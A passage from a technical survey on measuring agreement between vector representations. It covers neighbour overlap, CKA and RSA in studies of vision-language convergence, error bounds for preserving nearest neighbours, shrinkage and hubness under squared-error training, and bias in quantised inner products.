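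Chance does not explain the fall either. The overlap expected by chance for ten neighbours among 15 million items is less than one in a million, so agreement relative to chance rose from 14 times the expected level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% is evidence of only partial agreement, however far above chance it is.

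The remaining 0.008 is still too high to come from coarse agreement alone. If the models agreed perfectly on which items were the nearest 1% of 15 million but ranked them at random, each neighbour would have a 10 in 150,000 chance of being on the other list. The overlap would then be 0.00007, less than a hundredth of the observed figure. Duplicates are a likely explanation. Koepke and colleagues inspected the matches in the large galleries and found that most were near-copies their filter had missed, such as the same picture with a slightly different crop.

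Density can also change on one side only. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption to add images while keeping the captions fixed. Overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images of its own caption, while the caption's neighbours still belonged to other images. On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. RSA and CKA average over all pairs, so adding more items of the same kind mostly makes them more precise. Overlap at a fixed k covers a smaller region as the gallery grows, so two overlap scores are comparable only if k, the gallery size and the kind of pairing are similar.

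### Relations and distances

You et al. object to a different part of the argument. They say that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA cannot show which difference matters, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two factors, they used tree overlap, which compares the links that connect a whole set, and versions of both overlap measures that give less weight to a shared link if its length differs between the sets.

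They used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of models, as in the calibration study. After calibration, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap were above chance for every pair and generally rose with the size of the models. Requiring the distances to agree lowered both by similar amounts:

| Strictness, τ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerant) | 85.6% | 83.0% |
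| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 (moderate) | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The figures for neighbour overlap are consistent with the rescaled distances of shared neighbours differing by about 16% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. This is moderate agreement. Scores always fall as τ shrinks, so it is more informative that their rise with model size also flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that the contrast between relations and distances matters more than the contrast between local and global structure.

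The evidence about relations is stronger than the evidence about scale, because tree overlap responds mainly to local changes. Using a gallery of 1,024 items also doesn't resolve the objection about sample density.

### Newer models and better captions

The original claim included a prediction that alignment would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this prediction on 55 language models. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and checked how well it predicted the overlap of newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R², which has the same formula as FVE, was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than predicting the newer models' average. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

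Herbst and colleagues followed up this test and reported that the trend persists if the captions are informative enough. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several sets of 1,024 images and correlated overlap with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation of overlap with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M: short, synthetic | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia: short, noisy | 0.46 |
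| DOCCI: long, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The shortened DOCCI captions kept most of the correlation, so length alone does not explain the difference. Calibration did not change the correlation of 0.66. A test of science questions gave a higher correlation, 0.73, but a test of mathematical problems gave no significant correlation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One tests whether a trend line fitted to older models predicts the scores of new ones, and the other tests whether better models score higher within a mixed group of old and new ones. If overlap rises with model quality and then levels off, the old line mispredicts the new models, but the correlation across the mixed group is still positive. Herbst and colleagues also kept k at 10 and the gallery size at 1,024, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke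 and colleagues accept.

They also provide a scale for the scores. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between the image and text sides of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 between two models of the same kind. On that scale, the 2024 score of 0.16 showed real but limited agreement, and uninformative captions probably lowered it.

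### Where the three readings agree and conflict

The calibration study, the gallery study and the study of relations and distances all find that, when k is about 1% of the gallery, vision and language models share far more neighbours than they would by chance. All three also find that this overlap rises with capability, at least among the models in the 2024 study. None finds that the two kinds of model have the same full geometry.

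Gröger and colleagues call the ten nearest of 1,024 items local and say that local structure converges, whereas Koepke and colleagues call the same ten items coarse. Koepke and colleagues also regard overlap and global similarity as two views of one coarse agreement. If they were, calibration should have affected both trends alike, but only the trend in overlap survived it. The account of You and colleagues explains this difference, since CKA, unlike overlap, depends on distances. Their account is compatible with the gallery study if models increasingly agree on coarse relations but much less on distances or fine detail.

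Whether global structure agrees depends on the measure and the captions. On the Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions raised calibrated CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 and calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64. Global similarity is thus substantial, even if calibration removes most of its growth with capability. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as between vision models, but RSA was only 51–58% as high. Their RSA used only the ranks of the distances, so differences in the sizes of the distances cannot be the only reason the models disagree.

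Koepke and colleagues examined this gap by keeping only the largest principal components of each set. RSA between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them, while CKA hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the models share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. Their results by class fit that reading less well, because agreement between vision and language, relative to agreement between vision models, was about as good within classes as between them. RSA between class averages was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, it was 77–85% of the level between vision models.

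## When a small error guarantees the same neighbours

A map with no error reproduces its targets' neighbours exactly, so a small enough error should preserve them too. Suppose that every predicted vector lies within a distance e of its target. Write $r_{ij}$ for the distance between the targets of items i and j, and $\hat r_{ij}$ for the distance between their predictions. By the triangle inequality, moving one end of a line by at most e changes its length by at most e. Moving both ends therefore gives

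$$|\hat r_{ij}-r_{ij}|\le 2e.$$

Now suppose that j is closer to i than l is. In the worst case, the distance to j grows by 2e and the distance to l shrinks by 2e. The order is certain to survive if

$$r_{il}-r_{ij}>4e.$$

An item i keeps its list of k nearest neighbours if the gap between its distances to the k-th neighbour, j, and the next one, l, exceeds 4e. The worst case occurs when j and l lie on opposite sides of i, because moving i towards l then increases its distance to j and reduces its distance to l. If j and l lie in exactly the same direction from i, moving i along that line changes both distances equally, and a gap of 2e is enough.

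In prediction (c) of the four-point example, e is 0.2, so the required gap is 0.8. The distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours differ by 1.2 for A and D, which keep their nearest neighbour, and by only 0.2 for B and C, which lose theirs. The guarantee would cover all four items only if every error were below 0.05, which would put the fraction of variance explained (FVE) above 0.998.

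Retrieval tolerates larger errors because the targets it searches have not moved. Retrieval is certain to succeed for an item if every other target is more than 2e from the item's own target. In the example, the closest two targets are 1.0 apart and 2e is 0.4, so all four lookups succeed for (c).

### Average errors and crowded neighbours

Mean squared error (MSE) doesn't determine the largest error, e. With N items, one of them can have an error √N times the root mean square, which is about 17 times for 300 items. MSE does limit how many items can have large errors. At most 4% can have errors above five times the root mean square.

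In practice, errors can vary greatly from one vector to another. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a language model's activations from a small number of learned features. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) account for essentially all of the squared error. The mean squared error in those layers is therefore almost no guide to the error on the other tokens.

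The gaps between successive neighbours are also small. If N items are spread evenly through d dimensions, the number within a given radius grows as the d-th power of the radius. The distance to the k-th neighbour is then proportional to $(k/N)^{1/d}$, and the next neighbour is farther away by a fraction of about 1/(kd). With ten dimensions and ten neighbours, that is 1%, so the guarantee requires e to be below 0.25% of the distance to the tenth neighbour. The gaps shrink further as items are added, and halving them takes $2^d$ times as many items, which is twice as many on a line and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. These small gaps may be why Collell and Moens found that, even on training data, MSE had to be close to 0 before the overlap with the targets became reasonably large.

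High dimension adds a second difficulty, called distance concentration. The squared distance between two random vectors is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate. If the terms are independent, the sum has a mean proportional to d and a standard deviation proportional to √d. Taking the square root gives a distance that grows as √d while its spread stays constant. For normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, the figures are approximately these:

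| Coordinates | Mean distance | Standard deviation of the distances | Typical error at an FVE of 0.99 | Gap required, 4e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 1 | 10 | 40 |

With 10,000 coordinates, nearly all the distances lie within 3 of the mean, so a guarantee that requires a gap of 40 never applies.

Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the variance of the distances becomes negligible relative to their squared mean, the farthest item is eventually hardly farther away than the nearest. Bruch (2024) sets out this general theorem in *Foundations of Vector Retrieval*. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the nearest distance with the average one. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, simulated the consequences with 500 random points.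 As the number of coordinates rose to 10,000, the two highest cosine similarities moved closer together, and small perturbations changed the nearest neighbour more often.

Real embeddings are less extreme than vectors of independent random numbers. Bruch notes that they often vary in far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, and that when items form clusters, finding the right cluster is still meaningful even if the order within it is unstable.

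Concentrated distances can also still be in the right order. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, calculated how often an order survives when every coordinate of every item receives an independent random error with variance σ² and fourth moment μ₄ (the average of its fourth power). If y is closer to x than z is, the probability that it remains so is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert^2-\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2d(\mu_4+3\sigma^4)+8\sigma^2\big(\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\lVert x-z\rVert^2-(x-y)\cdot(x-z)\big)}}\right),$$

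where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the squared distances and the denominator is the size of the disturbance. If no single coordinate difference grows without limit, the order almost certainly survives in high dimension when the gap grows faster than √d. If the gap grows more slowly, the order becomes a coin toss. In their simulations, neighbours stayed correct in some cases where the relative difference between the nearest and farthest distances was vanishing.

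For the row with 10,000 coordinates, the guarantee required a gap of 40 between two distances. The formula shows that the errors change the difference between two distances by only about 0.17, so distances 0.35 apart keep their order 98% of the time. Among 1,000 items, the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours differ by about 0.25 on average, and those to the tenth and eleventh by about 0.03. The nearest neighbour therefore usually stays the same, while the order of the tenth and eleventh is nearly random.

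### Errors that items share

The formula assumes that each item's error is independent of the others. Suppose instead that part of the error is common to all of them, so that $f(x_i)=y_i+s+n_i$, where s is the same for every item and the $n_i$ are independent, with mean zero and mean squared length v. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\lVert s\rVert^2+v,\qquad E\big[\hat r_{ij}^2\big]=r_{ij}^2+2v.$$

The shared error s counts in full towards MSE but cancels from every distance. The independent errors don't cancel, so the errors of both items add to the expected squared distance between them. More generally, if errors have mean squared length m, are unrelated to the targets and have correlation ρ between two items, they add 2m(1 − ρ) to the expected squared distance. At the same MSE, this addition ranges from 0, when the two errors are identical, to 4m, when they are equal in size and opposite in direction.

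All the vectors in a group can also share the same error. A map that shifts every animal vector by one offset and every tool vector by another preserves the distances within each group, but it can make the groups overlap.

Rotation and rescaling move each item by a different vector, but in a coordinated way that keeps all the distances in order. Applied to perfect predictions, each of these changes can bring FVE down to 0:

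| Change to perfect predictions | FVE | Size that gives an FVE of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by a vector t | $1-\lVert t\rVert^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | length $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$ |
| Rotation by θ about the mean, for targets in a plane | $2\cos\theta-1$ | 60 degrees |
| Scaling by a factor a about the mean | $1-(1-a)^2$ | doubling |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and neighbour overlap, both with Euclidean distance, stay at 1 throughout. The last row also covers shrinkage towards the mean, which training on squared error encourages. In the other direction, Yamins and Nayebi prove that a nearly perfect score on linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) guarantees a small error after the best rotation and rescaling of the centred vectors. If CKA is nearly 1 but MSE is large, most of the error must therefore come from a shift, a rotation or a rescaling, or some combination of them.

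Whether such an error matters depends on how the predictions are used. If a later layer of a network separates A and B from C and D by a threshold at 1.6, prediction (c) keeps all four on the correct side. Prediction (a), which shifts every point by 3, puts all four above the threshold, so two are wrong. But if a program only groups the predicted vectors by their similarity to one another, (a) is perfect and (c) is not. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for six emotion vectors. It compares their relations to one another using CKA and RSA, and their positions in the model's own coordinates using the cosine between each vector and its counterpart.

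### The direction of an error

If two items are 1 apart, an error of length 0.1 in one of them changes their distance by 0.1 when it lies along the line between them. An error of the same length at right angles to that line changes the distance by only 0.005, since √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005. In many dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to any particular line, so random errors change distances much less than the worst case allows.

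Direction matters even more to a layer that reads the coordinates. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added errors of equal length to the final internal state of the language model GPT-2, and measured in nats, a unit of information, how far the model's predictions for the next word moved:

| Direction of the error | Average change in the predictions |
|---|---|
| Eight directions to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 nats |
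| Eight random directions | 0.56 nats |
| Eight directions in which the activations vary most | 0.12 nats |

All three kinds of error have the same squared length, so they give the same MSE. Quemy replaces the squared length of an error $\delta$ with $\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where the matrix $G$ weights each direction by its effect on the output. MSE is the special case in which every direction has equal weight.

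White and Singal (2026), in *Inner Product Aware Quantization*, derive a similar weighting for compressed vectors used in inner products with unknown queries. If rounding gives each coordinate c an independent error with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the inner product with a query q has an error variance of $\sum_c q_c^2\sigma_c^2$. Averaged over queries, this is MSE with each coordinate's error weighted by the mean of $q_c^2$. For queries of length 1, its maximum is the largest $\sigma_c^2$. Four coordinates with error variances of 0.01 each have the same MSE as one with 0.04 and three with 0, but their worst-case error variance is 0.01 instead of 0.04.

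### Coordinates that carry most of the variance

FVE weights the coordinates by their variance. It is the average of the FVE for each coordinate, weighted by that coordinate's share of the total variance. A map can therefore get a small coordinate entirely wrong at almost no cost. In this example, the first coordinate is ten times the one in the four-point example, and the map predicts it perfectly. Its predictions for the second coordinate are unrelated to the targets:

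| Item | Target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| C | (22, 1) | (22, −1) |
| D | (32, −1) | (32, −1) |

The first coordinate has a variance of 146 and an FVE of 1, and the second has a variance of 1 and an FVE of −1. The total is (146 − 1)/147 = 0.986. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, gives both coordinates equal weight:

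| Vectors | FVE | RSA (Spearman) | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.986 | 1 | 1 |
| Standardised | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Before standardising, A's nearest neighbour is B in both the targets and the predictions, because the first coordinate determines which vector is closest. After standardising, A's nearest neighbour among the targets is C, which has the same second coordinate as A, but among the predictions it is still B. Switching from MSE to a relational measure without standardising would not have revealed this mismatch, because both depend on the large first coordinate.

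In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found this pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations concentrate the variance in one direction. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

RSA can miss small features in the same way. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports that RSA's power to detect a dimension drops sharply when the dimension has low variance. In the embedding it tested, broad categories such as food and animals had high variance, while fine properties such as softness had little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one equally well. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in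 the layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%. When compared using RSA, the network closely resembled networks trained on the easy feature alone and differed greatly from those trained on the hard one.

Such dominance varies between models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four language models. When they removed one of the 768 coordinates from the last layer of XLNet, the cosines computed from the rest explained less than 3% of the variance in the original cosines. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder imbalance, with the largest coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average and the top five about 19%.

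Three adjustments are common, and they change different things:

- **Centring** subtracts the mean of each set. It removes a shared error from MSE and changes cosines, but not Euclidean distances. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in most models. It did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates also had very high variance.
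- **Standardising** also equalises the variances of the coordinates, and it gave the most consistent improvement in the same tests. Dividing both sets by the targets' standard deviations keeps any error in the spread of the predictions visible, while dividing each set by its own hides it.
- **Whitening** rotates the vectors to their principal components and gives each component a variance of 1, which also removes correlations between coordinates. As *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) notes, whitening a model's features changes their Euclidean distances, and so RSA, but not the fitted values of a regression on those features.

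Equal weights are not always better. If the small coordinates are mostly noise, standardising and whitening amplify it. Both methods also spread the variance over more dimensions, which makes distances more nearly equal and neighbours easier to disturb. Whitening the four targets above turns them into the corners of a square, so each item has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. When there are at least as many coordinates as items, whitening normally puts every pair of items at the same distance, so no neighbourhood structure remains.

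## How training on squared error changes the neighbours of predicted vectors

When several targets are compatible with one input, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) is their average. Averaging removes differences between items, so the predictions lie closer together than the targets. The predictions' neighbours then depend only on the part of the target that the input can predict.

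### The best prediction is an average

Let m(x) be the average of all targets y that can occur with the input x. For any output c,

$$E\big[\lVert y-c\rVert^2\mid x\big]=\lVert c-m(x)\rVert^2+s(x),\qquad s(x)=E\big[\lVert y-m(x)\rVert^2\mid x\big].$$

This follows from writing y − c as (y − m(x)) + (m(x) − c) and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because y − m(x) does. The term s(x) does not depend on c, so the error is lowest when c = m(x). If half the items with a given input have the target 0 and half have the target 2, the best output is 1, even though no item has that target.

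Setting c to the overall mean of the targets and averaging over all inputs gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(f(X))+\bar s,$$

where f is the best map and $\bar s$ is the average of s(x), which is also the map's MSE. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then Var(f(X))/Var(Y). At an FVE of 0.8, the best map's predictions have 80% of the variance of the targets. A network that memorises its training targets reproduces their full spread, but on new items any departure from m(x) only adds error.

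The same loss appears in the distances. If the unpredictable parts of items i and j are independent, then

$$E\big[\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\mid x_i,x_j\big]=\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2+s(x_i)+s(x_j).$$

*Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search* (Jégou, Douze and Schmid, 2011) derives this formula for compressed vectors, where the stored code takes the place of the input. Here the predictions leave out part of the targets, so the squared distances between predictions are too short on average, whereas adding independent errors to perfect predictions would make distances too long.

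Predicted distances have the same order as the expected squared target distances if the unpredictable variance s(x) is the same for every item, but may not if it varies. For example, suppose two items have predictions at distances 1 and 1.2 from that of a third, and unpredictable variances of 0.9 and 0.1. Leaving out the third item's variance, the expected squared target distances are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and 1.44 + 0.1 = 1.54, so the order reverses. Even when the expected order is right, the actual distance between two items can differ greatly from its expected value, and this matters most for items that lie close together.

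### A coordinate that the input does not reveal

Suppose each target is a point (u, v), where u and v are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.25. The input determines u but is independent of v. The average v for any given u is 0, so the map with the lowest MSE outputs (u, 0). Its MSE is 0.25 and the total variance is 1.25, which gives an FVE of 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80.

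Write Δu and Δv for the differences between two items. The squared target distance is (Δu)² + (Δv)² and the squared predicted distance is (Δu)². The variances of Δu and Δv are 2 and 0.5. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance t has variance 2t², so (Δu)² has variance 8 and (Δv)² has variance 0.5. The correlation of the squared distances is therefore

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{8\times 8.5}}=0.97.$$

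Both scores suggest a good map. Now take 1,000 such items and look for the ten nearest neighbours of an item at (0, 0):

1. Near the centre there are 1,000/(2π × 1 × 0.5) = 318 targets per unit of area. A circle that holds ten of them has an area of 0.031 and a radius of 0.1.
2. The predictions lie on a line, with 1,000/√(2π) = 399 of them per unit of length near the centre. The ten nearest lie within 0.0125 on either side.
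3. An item near enough in u to be one of these ten is also among the ten nearest targets only if its v is within about 0.1 of 0. That is a fifth of the standard deviation of v, so the probability is 0.16.

On average, 1.6 of the ten neighbours match those in the targets. All ten match those in the inputs, because the map leaves u unchanged.

The mismatch grows with the density of the items. Among 10,000 items, the circle's radius shrinks to 0.032 and on average only 0.5 of the ten neighbours match. Reducing the variance of v increases the number of matches only slowly. With a variance of 0.01, FVE would be 0.99, but only about a third of the neighbours among 1,000 items would match.

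Adding back the missing spread does not recover the correct neighbours. If the map added a random second coordinate with variance 0.25, the predictions would have exactly the same distribution as the targets, but each item's random value would be unrelated to its true value. FVE would therefore fall to 0.60, and at most about 1.4 of the ten neighbours would match.

The predictions' neighbours match the inputs' perfectly only if the input contains nothing irrelevant to the target. If the input also had an unrelated coordinate w with variance 0.25, the best map would drop w, and only 1.6 of the ten predicted neighbours would match the input's. Squared error alone therefore does not explain why predictions resembled the inputs more than the targets in Collell and Moens's experiments.

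### Why some targets become hubs

The missing coordinate also affects retrieval. In the example, the squared distance from the prediction for item i to the target of item j is (uᵢ − uⱼ)² + vⱼ². The second term depends only on the target, so it favours targets with v near 0 for every query.

Near the centre, a target at distance r from a prediction is the nearest one with probability exp(−1,000r²), the chance that no other target is closer. Summing this probability over all predictions shows that a target at (0, 0) is the nearest target for about 22 other items, while a target at (0, 0.1) is the nearest for almost none. The prediction for an item with u near 0 is nearest to its own target only 4.5% of the time.

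*Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its Proposition 2 shows that, on the training data, the largest singular value of the predictions is never greater than that of the targets, even without the penalty. For centred data, this value measures the spread of the vectors along the direction in which they vary most. A penalty λ further multiplies the fit along each input direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the singular value for that direction, so the fit shrinks most along the directions in which the inputs vary least.

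Their Proposition 1 explains why targets near the origin become hubs. For a query q and two targets,

$$\lVert q-y_2\rVert^2-\lVert q-y_1\rVert^2=\big(\lVert y_2\rVert^2-\lVert y_1\rVert^2\big)-2\,q\cdot(y_2-y_1).$$

If the queries have mean zero, the last term averages to zero, so the target closer to the origin is closer to the queries on average. The bracket is the same for every query, and only the last term depends on which query it is. Shrinking the queries reduces the last term and leaves the bracket alone. For random targets with 300 independent coordinates of variance 1, and queries of the same kind unrelated to them, the two terms have these standard deviations:

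| | Same for every query | Depends on the query |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 35 | 49 |
| Queries shrunk by half | 35 | 24 |
| Targets shrunk by half | 9 | 24 |

Shrinking the targets instead reduces the common term more than the other term. Shigeto and colleagues therefore trained the regression to predict inputs from targets, mapped every candidate target into the input space, and looked for the one nearest to the input. In the (u, v) example, this reversed map outputs u and every lookup succeeds. An irrelevant input coordinate w would not change this, because it would add the same amount to every candidate's distance.

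They tested the reversed map on translating words into English and on labelling pictures of animals. The regression for pictures trained on 40 kinds of animal, and the test used ten others. To measure hubs, they used the skewness of the number of queries for which each target is nearest, which rises when a few targets are nearest to very many queries:

| Task | Accuracy, usual direction | Accuracy, reversed | Skewness, usual direction | Skewness, reversed |
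|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.7% | 31.5% | 50.3 | 11.9 |
| French to English | 0.3% | 36.6% | 67.8 | 2.6 |
| Hindi to English | 2.9% | 31.1% | 23.8 | 10.5 |
| Image labelling | 22.6% | 41.3% | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Part of the gain in translation comes from a weak baseline. Mikolov and colleagues had reached 53% from English to Spanish with ordinary least squares, although they used different data and cosine similarity. Shigeto and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to the lengths of the targets. If every target has length 1, the common term in the formula is zero, and shrinking all the queries by the same factor does not change any ranking.

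Their Proposition 3 concerns two possible predictions at equal distances from the correct target. If targets are denser near the origin, the prediction farther out is more likely to have the correct target as its nearest target, because fewer other targets are close to it. Both predictions have the same squared error, but shrinkage favours the one nearer the origin, whose nearest target is more likely to be wrong.

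### Correcting the similarity instead of the map

Hubs also appear without shrinkage. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, mapped word vectors between languages with a rotation and compared them by cosine similarity, so shrinkage could play no part. Some words were still the nearest neighbours of too many others. Their correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), subtracts a measure of how crowded each vector's surroundings are:

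$$\mathrm{CSLS}(f(x),y)=2\cos(f(x),y)-r_T(f(x))-r_S(y).$$

Here $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the target y and its K nearest predictions, which is high for a hub, and $r_T(f(x))$ is the average cosine between the prediction and its K nearest targets. For a single query, $r_T$ is the same for every target, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it makes scores comparable between queries. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with a query and an $r_S$ of 0.55, while the correct word has a cosine of 0.55 and an $r_S$ of 0.35. Without $r_T$, the hub scores 2 × 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.65 and the correct word scores 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75.

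Conneau and colleagues compared CSLS with plain cosine similarity and with the inverted softmax, an earlier correction that estimates how likely a candidate is to translate back to the query. They fitted the rotation to a dictionary of 5,000 words and searched among 200,000. These are the percentages of words for which the top result was correct:

| From English to | Cosine | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
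|---|---|---|---|
| French | 74.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| German | 68.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Chinese | 40.6 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

CSLS raised accuracy from 42.6% to 66.1% when retrieving Italian translations of English sentences, and the results were essentially the same for K = 5, 10 and 50. Researchers still use it. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) describes K = 10 as standard practice, and *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS improves retrieval with embeddings from language models. It does not always help. *ADELT* (2023), which translates code between deep learning libraries, compared CSLS with plain cosine similarity for matching keywords and did not adopt it.

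CSLS changes which target a search returns but does not move any predicted vector, so the neighbour overlap between f(X) and Y, computed within each set, stays the same.

### Shrinkage in compressed vectors

Quantisation compresses a vector by storing each coordinate in a few bits. The code is then all that the decoder knows, so the reconstruction with the lowest MSE is again an average. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, describe a method for which the shrinkage has an exact value. With one bit per coordinate, it works as follows for a vector x of length 1 with d coordinates:

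1. Rotate x at random. When d is large, each coordinate is then approximately normal with variance 1/d.
2. Store only the sign of each coordinate.
3. To decode, replace each sign with the average of all coordinates that have that sign, which is ±√(2/(πd)), and undo the rotation.

The reconstruction $\tilde x$ has a squared length of d × 2/(πd) = 2/π, or 0.64, and its MSE is 1 − 2/π = 0.36. Over random rotations, the part of $\tilde x$ at right angles to x averages to zero. The part along x is the sum of d products, each of a coordinate's absolute value and √(2/(πd)). The absolute value also averages √(2/(πd)), so the sum is 2/π. For any query y,

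$$E[y\cdot\tilde x]=\frac{2}{\pi}\,y\cdot x.$$

Inner products of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.51 and 0.32 on average. The values are too small, but their expected order is correct because the factor is the same for every vector. Random error can still swap the order of two candidates with similar inner products.

*Pairwise Quantization* (Babenko, Arandjelović and Lempitsky, 2016) proves that decoding each code to the average of its vectors leaves inner products unbiased. This is compatible with the result above because Babenko and colleagues average over all the vectors that share a code, while Zandieh and colleagues fix one vector and average over rotations. Any least-squares prediction has the same asymmetry. Items with the same prediction have targets that average to that prediction, but items with the same target have predictions that tend, on average, to lie closer to the overall mean than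 the target does.

To remove the bias, Zandieh and colleagues use a second stage. They spend all but one of the available bits per coordinate on the code that minimises MSE and compute the residual, $r=x-\tilde x$. They then store the length of r and the signs of Sr, where S is a matrix of random normal numbers. The estimate of the inner product is

$$y\cdot\tilde x+\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{d}\,(Sy)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(Sr).$$

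The second term averages y · r, so the total averages y · x. In the experiments, the two-stage version estimated inner products better with few bits, but the plain version did better with more.

A simpler repair is to multiply the reconstruction by a number that restores its component along x. With one bit, that number is about π/2. The part of $\tilde x$ at right angles to x has a squared length of 2/π − (2/π)² = 0.23, and multiplying by π/2 raises it to 0.571. Removing the bias therefore raises MSE from 0.36 to 0.57. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) gives the inner-product errors for RaBitQ, a method that rescales in this way. The table compares them with the errors that Zandieh and colleagues give for the two-stage version, both multiplied by d and for a query of length 1:

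| Bits per coordinate | MSE of the plain code | Two-stage repair | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.57 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.56 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.012 |

Rescaling with two bits is more accurate than the two-stage repair with three bits. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) say the same of their earlier rescaling method in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*. That method also found more true nearest neighbours in their tests at two and four bits.

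A biased estimate is sometimes more useful than an unbiased one. Language models exponentiate inner products to compute the attention weight of each earlier token. A normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ² in an inner product multiplies its exponential by exp(σ²/2) on average, so extra variance distorts the weights. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, found that applying the two-stage repair to these inner products moved the attention weights further from their correct values at every bit budget tested. With four bits, the divergence was 2.25 times as large as with the plain code. *AXELRAM* (2026) also reports that the repair does harm at three bits or fewer. Moreover, the repaired estimate is unbiased only on average over random choices. *HyperQuant* (2026) points out that once a system has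 chosen its random rotation, each vector has a fixed error, which is generally not zero.

Jégou and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with distances. They added the missing variances from the pairwise formula back to the estimated squared distances between image features. This correction brought the average error from −0.044 to 0.002 but raised the variance of the error from 0.00146 to 0.00155, and searches returned worse results. The added term is larger for vectors with rare codes, which moves them down the ranking. They recommend the correction only when the distances themselves matter.

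### Training on relations or contrasts

A different approach is to change what the training minimises. Babenko and colleagues compress vectors so as to preserve their inner products with a set of queries q. Their loss is

$$\sum_{q}\sum_{j}\big(q\cdot x_j-q\cdot\tilde x_j\big)^2=\sum_j (x_j-\tilde x_j)^{\top}G\,(x_j-\tilde x_j),\qquad G=\sum_q qq^{\top}.$$

As in Quemy's weighted error, some directions count more than others, and G gives more weight to those in which the queries are large. The method multiplies the vectors by a matrix C with $C^{\top}C=G$ and then applies an ordinary quantiser. In a test on matching text with images, this reduced the squared error in cosine similarity by up to 43% for the same storage.

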